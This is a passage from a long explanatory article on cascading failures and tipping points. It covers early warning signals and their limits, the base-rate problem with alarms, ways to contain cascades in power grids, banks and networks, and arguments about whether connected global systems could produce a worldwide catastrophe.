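The more general version of the lake equation, dx/dt = a + bx − x³, shows that slowing down does not prove a jump is coming. When the feedback strength b is zero, the system never jumps, yet its recovery rate, 3x², falls to zero as it passes through x = 0. Variance and correlation would rise sharply before a change that is steep but smooth and fully reversible.

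Changes in the disturbances can also mimic a warning. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) gives the example of a once-in-a-century drought, which can raise the variance for as long as it stays in the window. The paper recommends checking that the variance and the correlation follow similar trends. This helps, but both can also rise if the weather or another outside influence gradually becomes more persistent, even if the system still recovers just as quickly.

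### The prosecutor's fallacy

Many studies have looked for warning signals in the records of systems that collapsed. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings argued in 2012 that this makes the signals look more reliable than they are. They simulated systems that were not approaching any threshold, and the few that collapsed by chance showed apparent warning signals unusually often.

A system that collapses by chance must first drift a long way from its usual state to get over the hill that separates it from collapse. It may also linger near the top, where the slope is gentle. Both make its last readings before the collapse vary more and make each reading more like the one before it, so a researcher who studies only collapsed systems will tend to find a "warning" even when conditions never worsened.

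Boettiger and Hastings called this a case of the *prosecutor's fallacy*. A prosecutor commits it by arguing that because an innocent person has only a one-in-a-million chance of matching the evidence, the defendant is almost certainly guilty. But if investigators searched a database of ten million people, they should expect about ten innocent matches. Similarly, even if researchers know how often collapsed systems showed a signal, they also need data on systems that survived to work out how often systems with that signal collapse.

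*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) analysed temperatures from ten beehives in northern Italy. Five had heavy infestations of a parasitic mite and eventually collapsed, while the other five received treatment and survived. Variance and correlation often rose in the collapsing hives, as the theory predicts, but they often rose in the healthy ones too.

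The researchers scored each indicator on how well it separated the two groups, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Indicator | Score, daily averages | Score, readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising correlation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

These scores are very uncertain because they come from only ten hives. Temperature was also a poor guide to colony strength, so the signals might work better on direct counts of bees. But more frequent readings would probably not be enough. In simulations of a colony approaching collapse, Proverbio and colleagues found no lasting, statistically significant signal in a year of data, however often they sampled it. With a much longer record, the signals took about 1,600 days to emerge.

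### Why an overloaded network may give no sign

A simple overload cascade may start without any slowing down beforehand. The five identical power lines described earlier survive the loss of one if each carries 80 units, but all fail if each carries 81. Until that first failure, every line works normally in both cases. A line's limit has no effect on how it responds to small changes in load below that limit, so those fluctuations can't be used to tell how close the limit is. Similarly, the dangerous pairs of firms in the model of Ecuador could look harmless until both failed.

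Small failures can be more informative than small fluctuations. If each failure causes an average of R further failures, and R is below 1, the average cascade contains 1/(1 − R) failures. That is 2 when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9, so a grid whose minor outages keep getting larger may be approaching the point where huge ones become possible. This method doesn't work when a network runs normally until one particular combination of failures occurs. In Watts's simulation, the effects of 999 shocks were of little use in predicting the effect of the remaining one.

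Voltages and frequencies in real grids also fluctuate and recover, and their recovery could slow before a collapse. Dai and colleagues cite a study that found rising variance or correlation before a cascading blackout in western North America in 1996. This evidence comes from a single blackout, which researchers chose to study because it had happened, so it is open to Boettiger and Hastings's objection.

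*A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* (2026) studies warning signals in networks whose nodes can tip. These signals compare many nodes with one another instead of following one over time, which could reduce the need for a long record. However, nodes normally differ from one another, and the variance across them works much better as a signal after subtracting each node's usual level, which requires earlier measurements of each node.

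### Can machine learning do better?

In 2021, Thomas Bury and colleagues trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to recognise approaching tipping points. Real examples are scarce, so they generated hundreds of thousands of short simulations from random equations. Some of the simulated systems were approaching one of three kinds of bifurcation, and the rest were approaching none. The network's predictions were generally better than those based on variance and correlation, including for models and real records it had not been trained on. It could also indicate which kind of bifurcation was coming.

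Training on random equations can work because very different systems behave alike close to the same kind of bifurcation. Later researchers have relied on this similarity even more heavily. The detector in *Universal early warning signals of phase transitions in climate systems* learned only from a simple model of a magnet, and often did better than the standard indicators on climate data. Such training helps less with jumps that happen far from a bifurcation. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* reports promising results from neural networks designed for rate-induced tipping.

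*Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) applies machine learning to the Atlantic's overturning circulation, using 50,000 simulated collapses in which a threshold, random noise and the speed of change can all play a part. Two hundred years before a collapse, the standard indicators could not distinguish the simulations that would tip from those that would not, so a neural network has plenty of room to improve on them. But good performance in simulations would not show that the network works on the real ocean, because the simulations may leave out whatever decides the outcome there. *Universal early warning signals of phase transitions in climate systems* points out that no one can confirm a model's prediction of a particular tipping event until it has happened.

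Error rates from these tests also need careful interpretation. Half the systems in a test set might tip, whereas tipping may be rare among the systems that people monitor.

### Why most alarms for a rare event are false

Suppose a government monitors 1,000 lakes, and 10 of them will collapse in the next decade. Its alarm flags 90% of the lakes that will collapse and 10% of those that won't.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
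|---|---|---|---|
| Will collapse | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Will not collapse | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

If 10 of 1,000 lakes are going to collapse, a detector that flags 90% of those and 10% of the safe lakes will raise 108 alarms, of which only 9, or about 8%, are correct. For half of its alarms to be correct, the detector would have to flag no more than about 0.9% of the safe lakes. If 200 of the lakes were going to collapse instead of 10, 69% of the original detector's alarms would be correct. The value of an alarm therefore depends on how common collapse is as well as on the quality of the detector.

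Repeated testing produces more false alarms. If the government tested the lakes every year, and each test of a safe lake had an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, about 65% of the safe lakes would have at least one false alarm within ten years.

An alarm that is usually wrong can still be useful. In the example, it raises the estimated chance of collapse from 1% to about 8%. If a treatment reliably prevented collapse and cost 5% as much as the damage a collapse would cause, it would be worth treating the flagged lakes but not all 1,000. The same calculation is much harder for the Atlantic circulation, because there is only one Atlantic circulation and nobody knows what chance of collapse to assume before taking the alarm into account.

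## Can a cascade be prevented or stopped?

Warnings of collapse are often wrong or late, so most protection has to be in place before anyone knows a failure is coming. Once failures start to spread, people can still limit the damage, but their options get worse quickly.

### Spare capacity, capital and variety

Spare capacity is the simplest protection against overload. The five identical power lines described earlier could survive the loss of one if each ran at no more than 80% of its limit. They could survive the loss of two if each ran at no more than 60%, but that would leave at least 40% of the capacity idle on an ordinary day. Motter and Lai note that cost severely limits capacity in networks that people build.

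A bank's equity serves the same purpose. In the earlier example of four banks, A owed 10 to each of B, C and D, which had equity of 5 each and failed if A lost more than 80. With equity of 7.5, they would fail only if A lost more than 115. With equity of 10, they would survive however much A lost, because they cannot lose more than A owes them. But if a fire sale then cut the price of their other loans by 10%, each bank would lose 5 of that equity and the threshold would fall back to 80. The owners bear the cost of a larger buffer, because they must put more of their own money behind the same loans.

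Variety protects against shared faults. Suppose a whole industry runs on one program, which has a 1% chance each year of a fault that stops everything. If half the companies switch to a second program with the same chance of an independent fault, the chance that everything stops in the same year falls to 0.01%, but the chance that at least half the industry stops rises to about 2%. The average share of the industry that stops is unchanged, so variety is worth paying for only if a total stoppage is more than twice as bad as a partial one. The companies also lose the savings from sharing a single design.

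The value of variety is hard to judge from one event. Winter Storm Fern brought extreme cold to the eastern two-thirds of the United States in January 2026. Grid Strategies, a consultancy whose report on the storm argues for more power lines between regions, says wind and solar performed well while fossil-fuel plants accounted for most generator outages. In *Testimony of James B. Robb* (2026), the head of NERC told Congress that gas, coal and nuclear plants supplied most of the electricity and renewables contributed modestly. Both accounts can be true, because plants that supply most of the power will often account for most of the outages too.

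### Which nodes to protect

Protecting every node is expensive, and which ones are best to protect depends on how failure spreads. *Streamlined approach to mitigation of cascading failure in complex networks* (2024) studies networks where a node fails once a certain fraction of its neighbours have failed, as in Watts's model. Nodes with few links do little harm when they fail, and nodes with many links survive the failure of one neighbour. The nodes in between fail easily and have enough links to spread the failure.

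In the earlier calculation for Watts's model, with a threshold of 0.18 and a mean degree of 5, each exposure leads to 1.33 new ones, so a failure can grow into a global cascade. Protecting half of the nodes with exactly five links, which is less than 9% of all nodes, lowers that number to 0.97, while protecting the same number of randomly chosen nodes lowers it only to 1.21. Protecting the best-connected nodes leaves it at 1.33, because one failed neighbour would not have made them fail. In Motter and Lai's overload model, however, the failure of a hub does the most damage, so a manager who assumed the wrong model could spend the whole budget on the wrong nodes.

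### One hundred ladders

Another precaution is to divide a network into modules, with many links inside each module and few between them. This limits how far a failure can travel, but a module with a shortage can draw less from the others.

*An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2019) illustrates the trade-off with 100 ladders. If they stand separately, each has a one-in-ten chance of falling, and the chance that all of them fall is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Tying them together makes each ladder much less likely to fall, but creates a real chance that they all fall at once.

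Suppose the tied bundle has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling. Each ladder is then 100 times less likely to fall, and the average number that fall drops from 10 to 0.1. Tying them together is better if losing 100 ladders is 100 times as bad as losing one, but it could be a terrible choice if someone's life depends on at least one ladder staying up. Links that make sense for an ordinary business may therefore be a bad choice where a total loss would be irreversible.

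### How many links are best?

In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011) looked for a compromise between isolation and dense connection. They simulated two networks of 2,000 nodes, in which each node had three links within its own network. A share p of the nodes in each network also had one link to the other network. Load spread as in the sandpile model, with each node's capacity equal to its number of links.

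As p rose from 0.1% to about 7.5%, the chance of a cascade that toppled more than half of a given network fell by about 70%. Most cascades are small, so the neighbouring network usually absorbed the load it received. Above 7.5% the chance rose again, because load returned more easily and large cascades crossed from the other network more often. Extra links also increased the nodes' capacity, which let more load build up.

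The best number of links depends on what the owners want to avoid.

| Goal | Best share of nodes with an outside link |
|---|---|
| Fewest small cascades in one network (up to 51 nodes) | 0% |
| Fewest medium cascades in one network (100 to 150 nodes) | 0% or 100% |
| Fewest large cascades in one network (over 1,000 nodes) | about 7.5% |
| Smallest extreme cascades across both networks | 0% |

The last two goals conflict because a network that adds links to protect itself makes the largest cascades in the combined system slightly larger. This effect mostly disappeared when Brummitt and colleagues moved existing links across the boundary instead of adding new ones, so its main cause was the added capacity and load.

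They also simulated the maps of two real grids in the south-eastern United States, which have eight links between them. Doubling these to 16 reduced the largest cascades in one of the grids. The model is a good reason to expect that some intermediate number of links is best, but engineers can't use 7.5% as a target, because sandpile grains don't obey the laws that govern electric currents.

### Borrowing power in a cold winter

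Recent American winters show the benefit of links more clearly than their danger. Between 24 January and 3 February 2026, grid operators declared 26 energy emergencies, two at the highest level, but according to Robb they never had to cut customers off deliberately. About a million people still lost power because ice brought trees down on local lines.

FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC published a review of the 2025/26 winter storms in September. Howland (2026), in *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms*, reports that transfers between regions and better preparation played key roles in avoiding planned blackouts. Earlier storms fit this account. According to Utility Dive, operators cut off more than 23 gigawatts of demand in a 2021 storm and more than 5.4 gigawatts in a 2022 storm, but none in two later storms, when some operators relied on imports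 from their neighbours. It also reports that PJM exported 7,650 megawatts during a period of peak demand in January 2025.

It is difficult to tell how much the transfers contributed, because FERC also credits new cold-weather standards, early commitments by generators and emergency government orders. Robb adds that Fern was milder than forecast and that closed schools and businesses reduced demand. The winter also did not test the risk side of the trade-off, because no cascade began that could have spread along the same lines. A neighbour can help only if it has spare power and the lines have capacity to carry it. *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements* (Walton, 2026) reports NERC's warning that limits on power lines and gas pipelines could cause shortages in parts of the Midwest, the Southeast and New England this winter.

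### Sacrificing part of the network

Once failures are spreading through a power grid, its operators may have to give up one part to save the rest. They can split the grid into islands so that failures in one cannot reach the others. But an island that consumes more power than it generates must quickly cut demand or collapse. If its demand is 100 and its generation is 75, it must cut a quarter of its demand. Italy became such an island in 2003 and lost power, while most of the continent kept it.

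Islands can also form by accident. Motter and Yang (2017), in *The Unfolding and Control of Network Cascades*, describe how line failures split the western North American grid into five islands in July 1996, in a blackout that affected more than two million customers. An operator who chooses where to split the grid can try to leave each island with enough generation to meet its own demand.

*Load shedding* means deliberately cutting off some customers so that the grid can keep serving the others. The earlier example of unequal power lines shows why load shedding has to happen early. Five lines share a load of 405 equally. One fails, leaving four with capacities of 100, 130, 150 and 200.

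| When the operator acts | Load the operator must cut | Share of all load |
|---|---|---|
| After the first failure | 5 | 1% |
| After the second | 15 | 4% |
| After the third | 105 | 26% |
| Later | none left to save | 100% |

Surprisingly, deliberately removing more nodes can also limit a cascade. *Cascade control and defense in complex networks* (Motter, 2004) applied Motter and Lai's overload model to networks of 5,000 nodes with large hubs and 50% spare capacity. Removing the five busiest nodes set off a cascade that left about 6% of the network connected. When Motter immediately removed many of the least busy nodes as well, about 60% stayed connected.

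Removing nodes at the edge of the network works because every node creates traffic as well as carrying it. Edge nodes carry little for others, but their own traffic travels a long way through busier nodes, so removing them reduces the load on those nodes. Motter calls the defence costless because nobody has to build anything, but the owners of the removed nodes lose the use of them. The defence also requires confidence that a large cascade is coming. If it always loses 40% of the network and an unchecked cascade loses 94%, it reduces the average loss only if the chance of such a cascade is above about 43%.

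### Stopping the clock

Markets and banks can sometimes interrupt a cascade by pausing. In the flash crash, the price of the E-Mini began to recover after a five-second halt in trading. A halt stops sales from triggering further sales and gives buyers time to return. The timing suggests the halt helped, but one crash is not enough to establish what would have happened without it. Halts also block people who need to trade, and traders who expect one may rush to sell before it starts.

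The case for a pause is clearer in the earlier example of a bank run, where the bank could repay everyone as long as depositors withdrew no more than 40 of their 100. Suppose the bank announces in advance that it will stop paying out at 40. The remaining depositors then know that its loans will cover their money, so they have no reason to run. But people with urgent bills may have to wait for their savings, and the promise works only if the loans are sound.

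Schweitzer says such interventions aim to slow the breakdown, so that people have time to act before the system reaches its lowest point. On this account, central banks were in effect delaying the breakdown in 2008, and to do so they accepted the failure of some smaller banks.

### Why speed is the limit

Motter and Yang point out that collecting and processing data about a network must take less time than the cascade needs to spread. In a power grid, operators need to detect the problem before the first secondary failures. A central controller can in principle find the best response for the whole grid, but it needs information from every part of the grid. Local controllers need less information and less computing, but the response that is best for one area may harm the grid as a whole.

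Automatic protection is fast enough to stop a cascade, but most of it protects a single piece of equipment. A device that disconnects a power plant at high voltage may save machinery that would take months to replace. In Spain in 2025, such disconnections raised the voltage at other plants, and the automatic load shedding that followed was designed for the opposite problem. Removing the protection could damage plants and make recovery even slower. Engineers can instead require equipment to tolerate brief disturbances, and vary the settings so that fewer devices disconnect at the same moment. Both changes leave some equipment exposed for longer.

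### Going over the threshold and back

Because a system takes time to leave an equilibrium that has just disappeared, it can cross a tipping point and still recover if conditions improve soon enough. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, derived a rule for how far and how long a system can exceed its threshold. For the lake equation, if the stress rises and falls along a smooth curve, the rule says that the system is safe when

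peak excess × (time above the threshold)² < about 2.3

A stress that peaks at 0.01 above the threshold is therefore safe for about 15 time units, and one that peaks at 0.04 for about half as long. The rule assumes that the stress changes slowly. *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024) finds that the safe time shrinks faster for larger overshoots, so quadrupling the height of a large peak can cut the safe time to as little as a quarter. Random fluctuations add some risk of tipping even during an overshoot that is safe under the rule.

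Slow systems allow more time to reverse an overshoot. *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate* (Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to four parts of the climate system. Mongabay (2021) reports that the paper classes the Amazon forest and the Indian monsoon as fast, because crossing the threshold could cause irreversible change within decades. Ice sheets and the Atlantic overturning circulation take longer, according to UKCEH, the research centre where one of the paper's authors works. Co-author Joe Clarke called it fortunate that the thresholds believed to be closest belong to slow systems. A brief overshoot of Greenland's threshold might therefore be reversible, but only if warming falls again, and nobody knows exactly where the threshold is or when an overshoot began.

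Another part of the system can also cause an overshoot. *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (2026) extends the rule to two systems that change at very different speeds, where one influences the other. If the push from the first is brief enough, the second may cross its threshold and still recover, which would stop the cascade there.

Once a system has tipped, hysteresis makes it much harder to restore. If the stress in the lake equation is 0.395, reducing it by slightly more than 0.01 early on is enough to prevent the jump, but reversing the jump requires a reduction of 0.78.

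### Starting again

Recovery equipment is useful whatever caused the collapse, even if nobody foresaw the cause. For a power grid, it includes *blackstart* units (generators that can start without outside electricity) and telephones that work during a blackout. Owners have to maintain and test this equipment even though it may not be needed for years.

Blackstart units, the generators used to restart a collapsed grid, also have to survive the event that brings down the rest of it. *FERC and NERC Review of Winter Storm Gas Failures Lacks Transparency*, a commentary from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, reports that some blackstart units had unplanned outages during the winter storms Gerri and Heather. A grid that collapsed in that cold might have lacked some of the generators it needed to restart. Counting blackstart units therefore overstates a grid's ability to recover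 if the weather that causes a collapse can also disable many of them.

### Do small failures prevent large ones?

Some researchers argue that suppressing small failures makes large ones worse. In the sandpile model that Brummitt and colleagues simulated, a grain had a 1% chance of vanishing each time it moved. In the long run, as many grains must vanish as arrive, so each new grain must cause 100 moves on average. If fewer of these moves happen in small avalanches, more must happen in larger ones. Conversely, Daniel Cajueiro and Roberto Andrade showed in 2010 that deliberately triggering small and medium avalanches makes large ones rarer.

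The same argument applies to systems where danger builds up until a small failure releases it. Forests are the standard example, because putting out small fires leaves more vegetation to burn and so raises the risk of a large fire. The evidence for this is strongest in dry forests that used to burn often and lightly. The effect is smaller in forests that naturally burn at intervals of a century or more, where a few decades of firefighting make little difference to the amount of fuel. Managers can also remove fuel themselves by thinning the trees or burning small areas on purpose.

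The sandpile is only an analogy for power grids, because the demand that a small blackout would have interrupted doesn't accumulate in the wires when operators prevent it. The danger can grow only if people respond to the grid's good record by running it closer to its limits or investing less. Brummitt and colleagues cite grid models in which upgrades that prevent small blackouts can increase the risk of large ones. Other models give a different result. In one from 2014, Heiko Hoffmann and David Payton found that upgrading randomly chosen lines, much like preventive maintenance, disrupted the build-up of large groups of lines close to failure. A convincing test would compare real grids before and after such upgrades.

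Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam suggest another mechanism, in which people and organisations learn from small failures. FERC attributes part of the good performance in 2026 to recommendations from reviews of earlier storms. But the same agencies reviewed Fern, during which operators cut nobody off, so people can learn from near misses too.

Suppression may be worthwhile even where it makes large failures more likely. Suppose that each decade it prevents ten small blackouts costing 1 each, but raises the chance of a blackout costing 100 from 5% to 10%. It saves 10 and adds an average cost of 5. Suppression becomes a net loss if the large blackout costs more than 200, so the argument against suppression is strongest for failures that a society could not easily survive.

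### Who pays for safety?

A safety margin protects others as well as whoever pays for it. For example, ten companies might each be able to buy a buffer for 3 that saves, on average, 1 for its owner and 0.5 for each of the other nine. No company buys one, because it would pay 3 to save itself 1. But if all ten did, each would pay 3 and save 5.5. *Control of cascading failures using protective measures* (2024) studies this problem by combining Watts's threshold model with a game in which protection is costly. The outcome depends on how well protection works, how much a failure costs and how likely failed nodes are to recover.

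Precautions that protect one network can make another less safe. Brummitt and colleagues joined a network with three internal links per node to one with four, which gave the second network more capacity. Cascades spreading from the higher-capacity network to the other were on average 25% larger than those going the other way. They suggest that this could lead to an arms race, in which each network adds capacity to protect itself from its neighbour. The lower-capacity network was safest when about 5% of nodes had links to the other network, and the higher-capacity one when about 30% did, so no single level of linking was safest for both.

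Mandatory standards can solve the first problem by making everyone pay at once. Banking regulators do this with capital requirements, and NERC does it with requirements to prepare for cold weather. Standards help with the second problem only if the regulator examines the whole system, because a data centre that switches to backup power whenever the voltage dips briefly may look safe to an inspector who checks one building at a time.

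## Could a cascade cause a global catastrophe?

No cascade has killed a tenth of humanity. Some researchers argue that one now could, because trade, finance, travel and computing have joined most of the world into a single system. Failures can spread further than before, and more of the world relies on the same crops, suppliers and software, so more of it can fail at once. If a failure reached everywhere, there would be no unaffected region to help with repairs.

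### When the money for repairs runs out

Helbing (2013), in *Globally networked risks and how to respond*, argues that larger systems, thinner safety margins, denser connections and rapid innovation could make the world's networks unstable. They might then get out of control even if everyone running them was skilled and careful. He compares this to a crowd in which, above a certain density, people push one another even without meaning to, the pushes add up, and one person's fall can bring down others.

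In one of his simulations, an infection spreads among 2,500 nodes, mostly between neighbours but also along a few long-distance links that represent air routes. Each recovery costs 80 units of money, and each healthy node earns 1 unit per step, so the network's income can pay for about 31 recoveries per step. While the money lasts, 40% of infected nodes recover each step. Spending therefore exceeds income once more than about 76 nodes, or 3%, are infected. If infections stay above that level long enough, the savings run out, nodes stop recovering, and the infection spreads explosively.

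Helbing concludes that people should try hardest to stop a cascade at the start, when it may not look like a problem. But the simulation shows only that such a collapse is possible under its rules. Real societies can borrow, ration and postpone other spending. Nobody has measured how much of the world economy would have to fail before the rest could no longer afford repairs.

### Crises that arrive together

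A society that could handle one crisis might not be able to handle three at once. In *Synchronous failure*, Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues (2015) describe three patterns they expect to combine in future global crises. In a *long fuse big bang*, stress builds slowly until a society can no longer cope, and then the society changes abruptly. In *simultaneous stresses*, two or more pressures act on the same system. Sometimes none of them would do any harm alone, just as an outbreak of malaria needs both the parasite and the mosquito. A *ramifying cascade* is a cascading failure in a tightly connected network.

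Homer-Dixon and colleagues apply these patterns to 2008, when the price of oil rose from $90 a barrel in January to nearly $150 in June, the month petrol in the United States passed $4 a gallon. They suggest that people with long commutes from new suburbs could then no longer afford their mortgages, and that their defaults helped merge an energy crisis and a financial crisis into one. But American house prices had been falling since 2006, and several mortgage lenders had failed in 2007, so expensive petrol is more likely to have worsened the financial crisis than to have started it. Homer-Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about the trigger.

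In *Global polycrisis*, Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024) define the term as crises in several global systems that are causally entangled and significantly worsen humanity's prospects. In the landscape picture, where a system's state is a ball resting in a valley, slow *stresses* make the valley shallower and a sudden *trigger* knocks the ball out. The *crisis* is the harmful period before the ball settles again. A stress, trigger or crisis in one system can affect another. Russia's invasion of Ukraine, for example, triggered crises in energy and food.

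### Can useful inventions make the world fragile?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared inventing things to drawing balls from an urn that might contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In *The fragile world hypothesis*, Manheim (2020) argues that individually harmless technologies could also be dangerous if enough of them accumulate. He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, the world will become so fragile that a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

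The argument starts from a simple formula. If a system needs all N of its parts, and each fails independently with probability F in a given year, then

chance that the system fails = 1 − (1 − F)^N

With F at 1%, a system of 10 parts has about a 10% chance of failing, and a system of 100 parts has a 63% chance. If each of the 100 parts has an independent, equally reliable backup, the chance falls to about 1%.

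Backups may not be independent. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory, which had shut down.

Manheim says fragility will end in collapse only if three more things are true. People must be unable to go back to simpler technology, perhaps because they have scrapped the old machines and lost the workers who understood them. Failures must be rare enough that systems become too complex to maintain or replace before one happens. And failures must either spread from one system to another or have a shared cause.

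He also says the hypothesis would be wrong if new technology made critical systems sturdier, growing wealth made backups easy to afford, or engineers became good at finding hidden weaknesses. Computer networks are already an exception to the trend because their designers planned for failures.

The yearly risk of collapse can stay above zero forever without making collapse certain. If the risk stayed at 0.1% a year, the chance of a collapse within a thousand years would be 63%. If it started at 0.1% and halved every century, the chance of a collapse ever happening would be about 18%. The hypothesis therefore depends on whether people keep making systems fragile faster than they learn to make them safe. Manheim gives good economic reasons to expect too little spending on safety, but no measurements showing that the risk of collapse is rising.

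### Four parts of a catastrophe

Lists of global catastrophic risks usually name things that could start a disaster, such as asteroids and pandemics. In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) argue that these lists leave out most of what determines how bad the disaster would be, and they divide the risk into four parts.

A *hazard* is the event or process that directly sets off the harm. Some hazards, such as asteroids, come from outside human society, but people create many of the most worrying ones, including nuclear weapons. *Vulnerability* is the property of a system that determines how large a catastrophe a given hazard would cause. Arnscheidt and colleagues think the world is growing more vulnerable because it is becoming more connected, less varied, and more dependent on technology that no single person fully understands. *Amplification*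 is the process by which a hazard causes far more damage than its direct impact. A system can be vulnerable for decades before a hazard strikes and amplification begins.

*Latent risk* is dormant under present conditions but becomes active under others. For example, governments might one day cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. If they stopped suddenly after many years, the planet would warm very quickly. That danger would stay dormant for as long as the spraying continued.

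Amplification can involve a tipping point, but Arnscheidt and colleagues stress that it doesn't have to. Two hazards may do more damage together than they would separately, or one may set off another.

### Bad harvests and export bans

Between 2006 and mid-2008, the average world price of food nearly doubled. Homer-Dixon and colleagues report that researchers generally blame bad weather, the use of crops for fuel, and expensive oil. Several important producers then banned exports, which pushed prices up further. Tens of millions of people suffered, and malnutrition in poor countries rose temporarily.

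A larger version of this might begin with a drought in several exporting regions at once. Suppose the world grows 100 units of grain. Exporting countries grow 60, use 40 and sell 20 to importing countries, which grow the other 40. The drought cuts the exporters' harvest by a tenth.

| | World harvest | Used by exporters | Available to importers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Drought, trade continues | 94 | 40 | 54 |
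| Drought, exporters ban half of the remaining sales | 94 | 40 | 47 |

The hazard is the drought, which reduces the world's harvest by 6%. Importers lose 10% because exporters supply their own people first, and export bans amplify that loss to 22%. Bans can also lead to more bans, because each one raises prices elsewhere and gives other governments a reason to impose their own.

The importers are vulnerable if they have no reserves, but a stockpile of 13 units would cover the whole shortfall for a year. The world is vulnerable because a few countries, companies and kinds of grain dominate its food supply. The latent risk is that farmers almost everywhere depend on fuel, fertiliser and spare parts from elsewhere. If hunger led to wars that cut these off, the next harvest would be smaller even in countries the drought had missed.

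None of the losses in the table requires a tipping point. If the rain returns and governments lift the bans, importers have 60 units again the following year, though many people may have died by then.

Countries could also prevent much of the harm by feeding people grain that would normally go to animals. More than a third of the world's cereals are used as animal feed. If the importers in the example used 20 of their 60 units this way, they could make up the missing 13 by keeping fewer animals. But poor countries feed much less grain to animals and cannot outbid rich ones for imports, so many people could starve while the world still had enough food. To kill a tenth of humanity, the shortage would probably have to be much larger or last for years, as it might if a nuclear war cooled the climate. It is more plausible that export bans would worsen such an enormous shock than that they alone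 would turn a moderate shock into a global catastrophe.

### Six days in the Suez Canal

On 23 March 2021, the container ship *Ever Given* ran aground and blocked the Suez Canal for six days. Arnscheidt and colleagues say this clearly shows how small hazards can be amplified. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Blockage of the Suez Canal, March 2021* reports that more than 430 ships had to wait and that the blockage held up about $9 billion of trade a day.

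That figure is the value of the delayed goods, most of which were late rather than lost. Global Trade Review's *Suez Canal cleared, but disruption 'could last months'* cites an estimate by the insurer Allianz that a week's closure would cost world trade $6 billion to $10 billion. Even $10 billion is about 0.04% of the nearly $25 trillion of goods that countries traded in 2022. Down To Earth's *2021 Suez Canal blockage resulted in $89 million loss to Maersk Line* reports that the shipping company lost nearly $89 million.

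Delays spread well beyond the canal, and the South China Morning Post reported growing backlogs in some important ports, which were already struggling with the effects of the pandemic. But an alternative route and some spare capacity were enough to contain the damage. Many ships went around southern Africa, and once the canal reopened it handled more than 100 ships on its busiest days, about twice the normal number. The queue had cleared by 3 April.

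A longer disruption is more serious. The transport economist Theo Notteboom says in the University of Gothenburg's *The cost of the Suez Canal blockage* that the consequences were much greater when many ships later avoided the canal for a long time. Even then, trade continued by the longer route.

### A pandemic that reached everywhere

COVID-19 is a better test because it affected the whole world at once. An article published by the IMF (2020) early in the pandemic predicted massive disruptions this century that might threaten society's existence. The virus spread quickly along air routes, which carried twice as many passengers in 2019 as in 2000. Economic trouble then spread through trade, as a shortage of computer chips from Asia made new cars scarce in the United States. Heavy government spending also triggered inflation, according to Lawrence and colleagues.

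Other systems, including electricity and the internet, kept working, and the world's cereal harvest in 2020 was the largest up to that time. The world economy shrank by about 3% in 2020 but was larger in 2021 than in 2019. The World Health Organization estimated that about 15 million more people than normal died in 2020 and 2021. That is about 0.2% of humanity, less than one-fiftieth of the usual threshold for a global catastrophe.

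This resilience was partly due to emergency action. Governments supported incomes, central banks supported markets, and scientists developed vaccines within a year. COVID-19 also killed mainly older people. A disease that killed a large share of working-age adults might keep power station and water supply workers at home, and their absence could cause deaths beyond those from the disease itself.

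The absence of a catastrophic cascade so far is good evidence against a very high risk, but not against a lower one that would still be alarming. Suppose the world has been closely connected for fifty years. If the risk had been 5% a year, the chance of avoiding a catastrophic cascade for that long would have been only 8%. At 1% a year, it would have been 61%.

### Is there a planetary threshold?

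Some arguments about global collapse assume that nature as a whole could tip. Brook, Ellis and colleagues (2013), in *Does the terrestrial biosphere have planetary tipping points?*, doubt that life on land could. They argue that a global tipping point is likely only if ecosystems everywhere face similar pressures and respond in similar ways, or if strong connections carry changes quickly between continents.

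Brook and colleagues examined climate change, the conversion of land to human use, the break-up of habitats and the loss of species, and concluded that none of these meets the conditions for a global tipping point. When habitats break up, some animal populations collapse once only 10% to 30% of the original habitat is left, but the threshold depends on the species and the surrounding land, and some places have no threshold. Many abrupt local changes at different times add up to a fairly smooth global change. Distant ecosystems can affect each other. For example, snow geese that feed on farmland in the western United States have become so numerous that they have badly damaged Arctic marshes. But Brook and colleagues think such links are too few and too weak to tip the whole planet.

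*Multiscale regime shifts and planetary boundaries* (2013) notes that life on Earth has gone through abrupt, planet-wide changes before, but says that scientists do not understand how local shifts might lead to global ones. *On the Origin of Planetary-Scale Tipping Points* (Lenton and Williams, 2013) adds that past global tipping points were rare and arose from planet-wide interactions instead of from one local ecosystem triggering a shift in the next. This makes interactions between parts of the climate a more plausible route to a global tipping point than a chain of collapsing forests. *Global Change*, a post from Ellis's research group, the Anthroecology Lab, accepts that nobody yet has the evidence or the models to settle the question.

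Brook and colleagues also worry that belief in a global threshold makes people complacent before it is crossed and fatalistic afterward. But their doubts about ecosystems do not apply directly to human society, because prices and software updates can reach every continent within seconds and companies all over the world run the same programs. Human networks therefore come much closer to the conditions for a global jump, though nobody has measured where such a jump would occur or shown that the world economy has a second stable state.

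### Can anyone test for a polycrisis?

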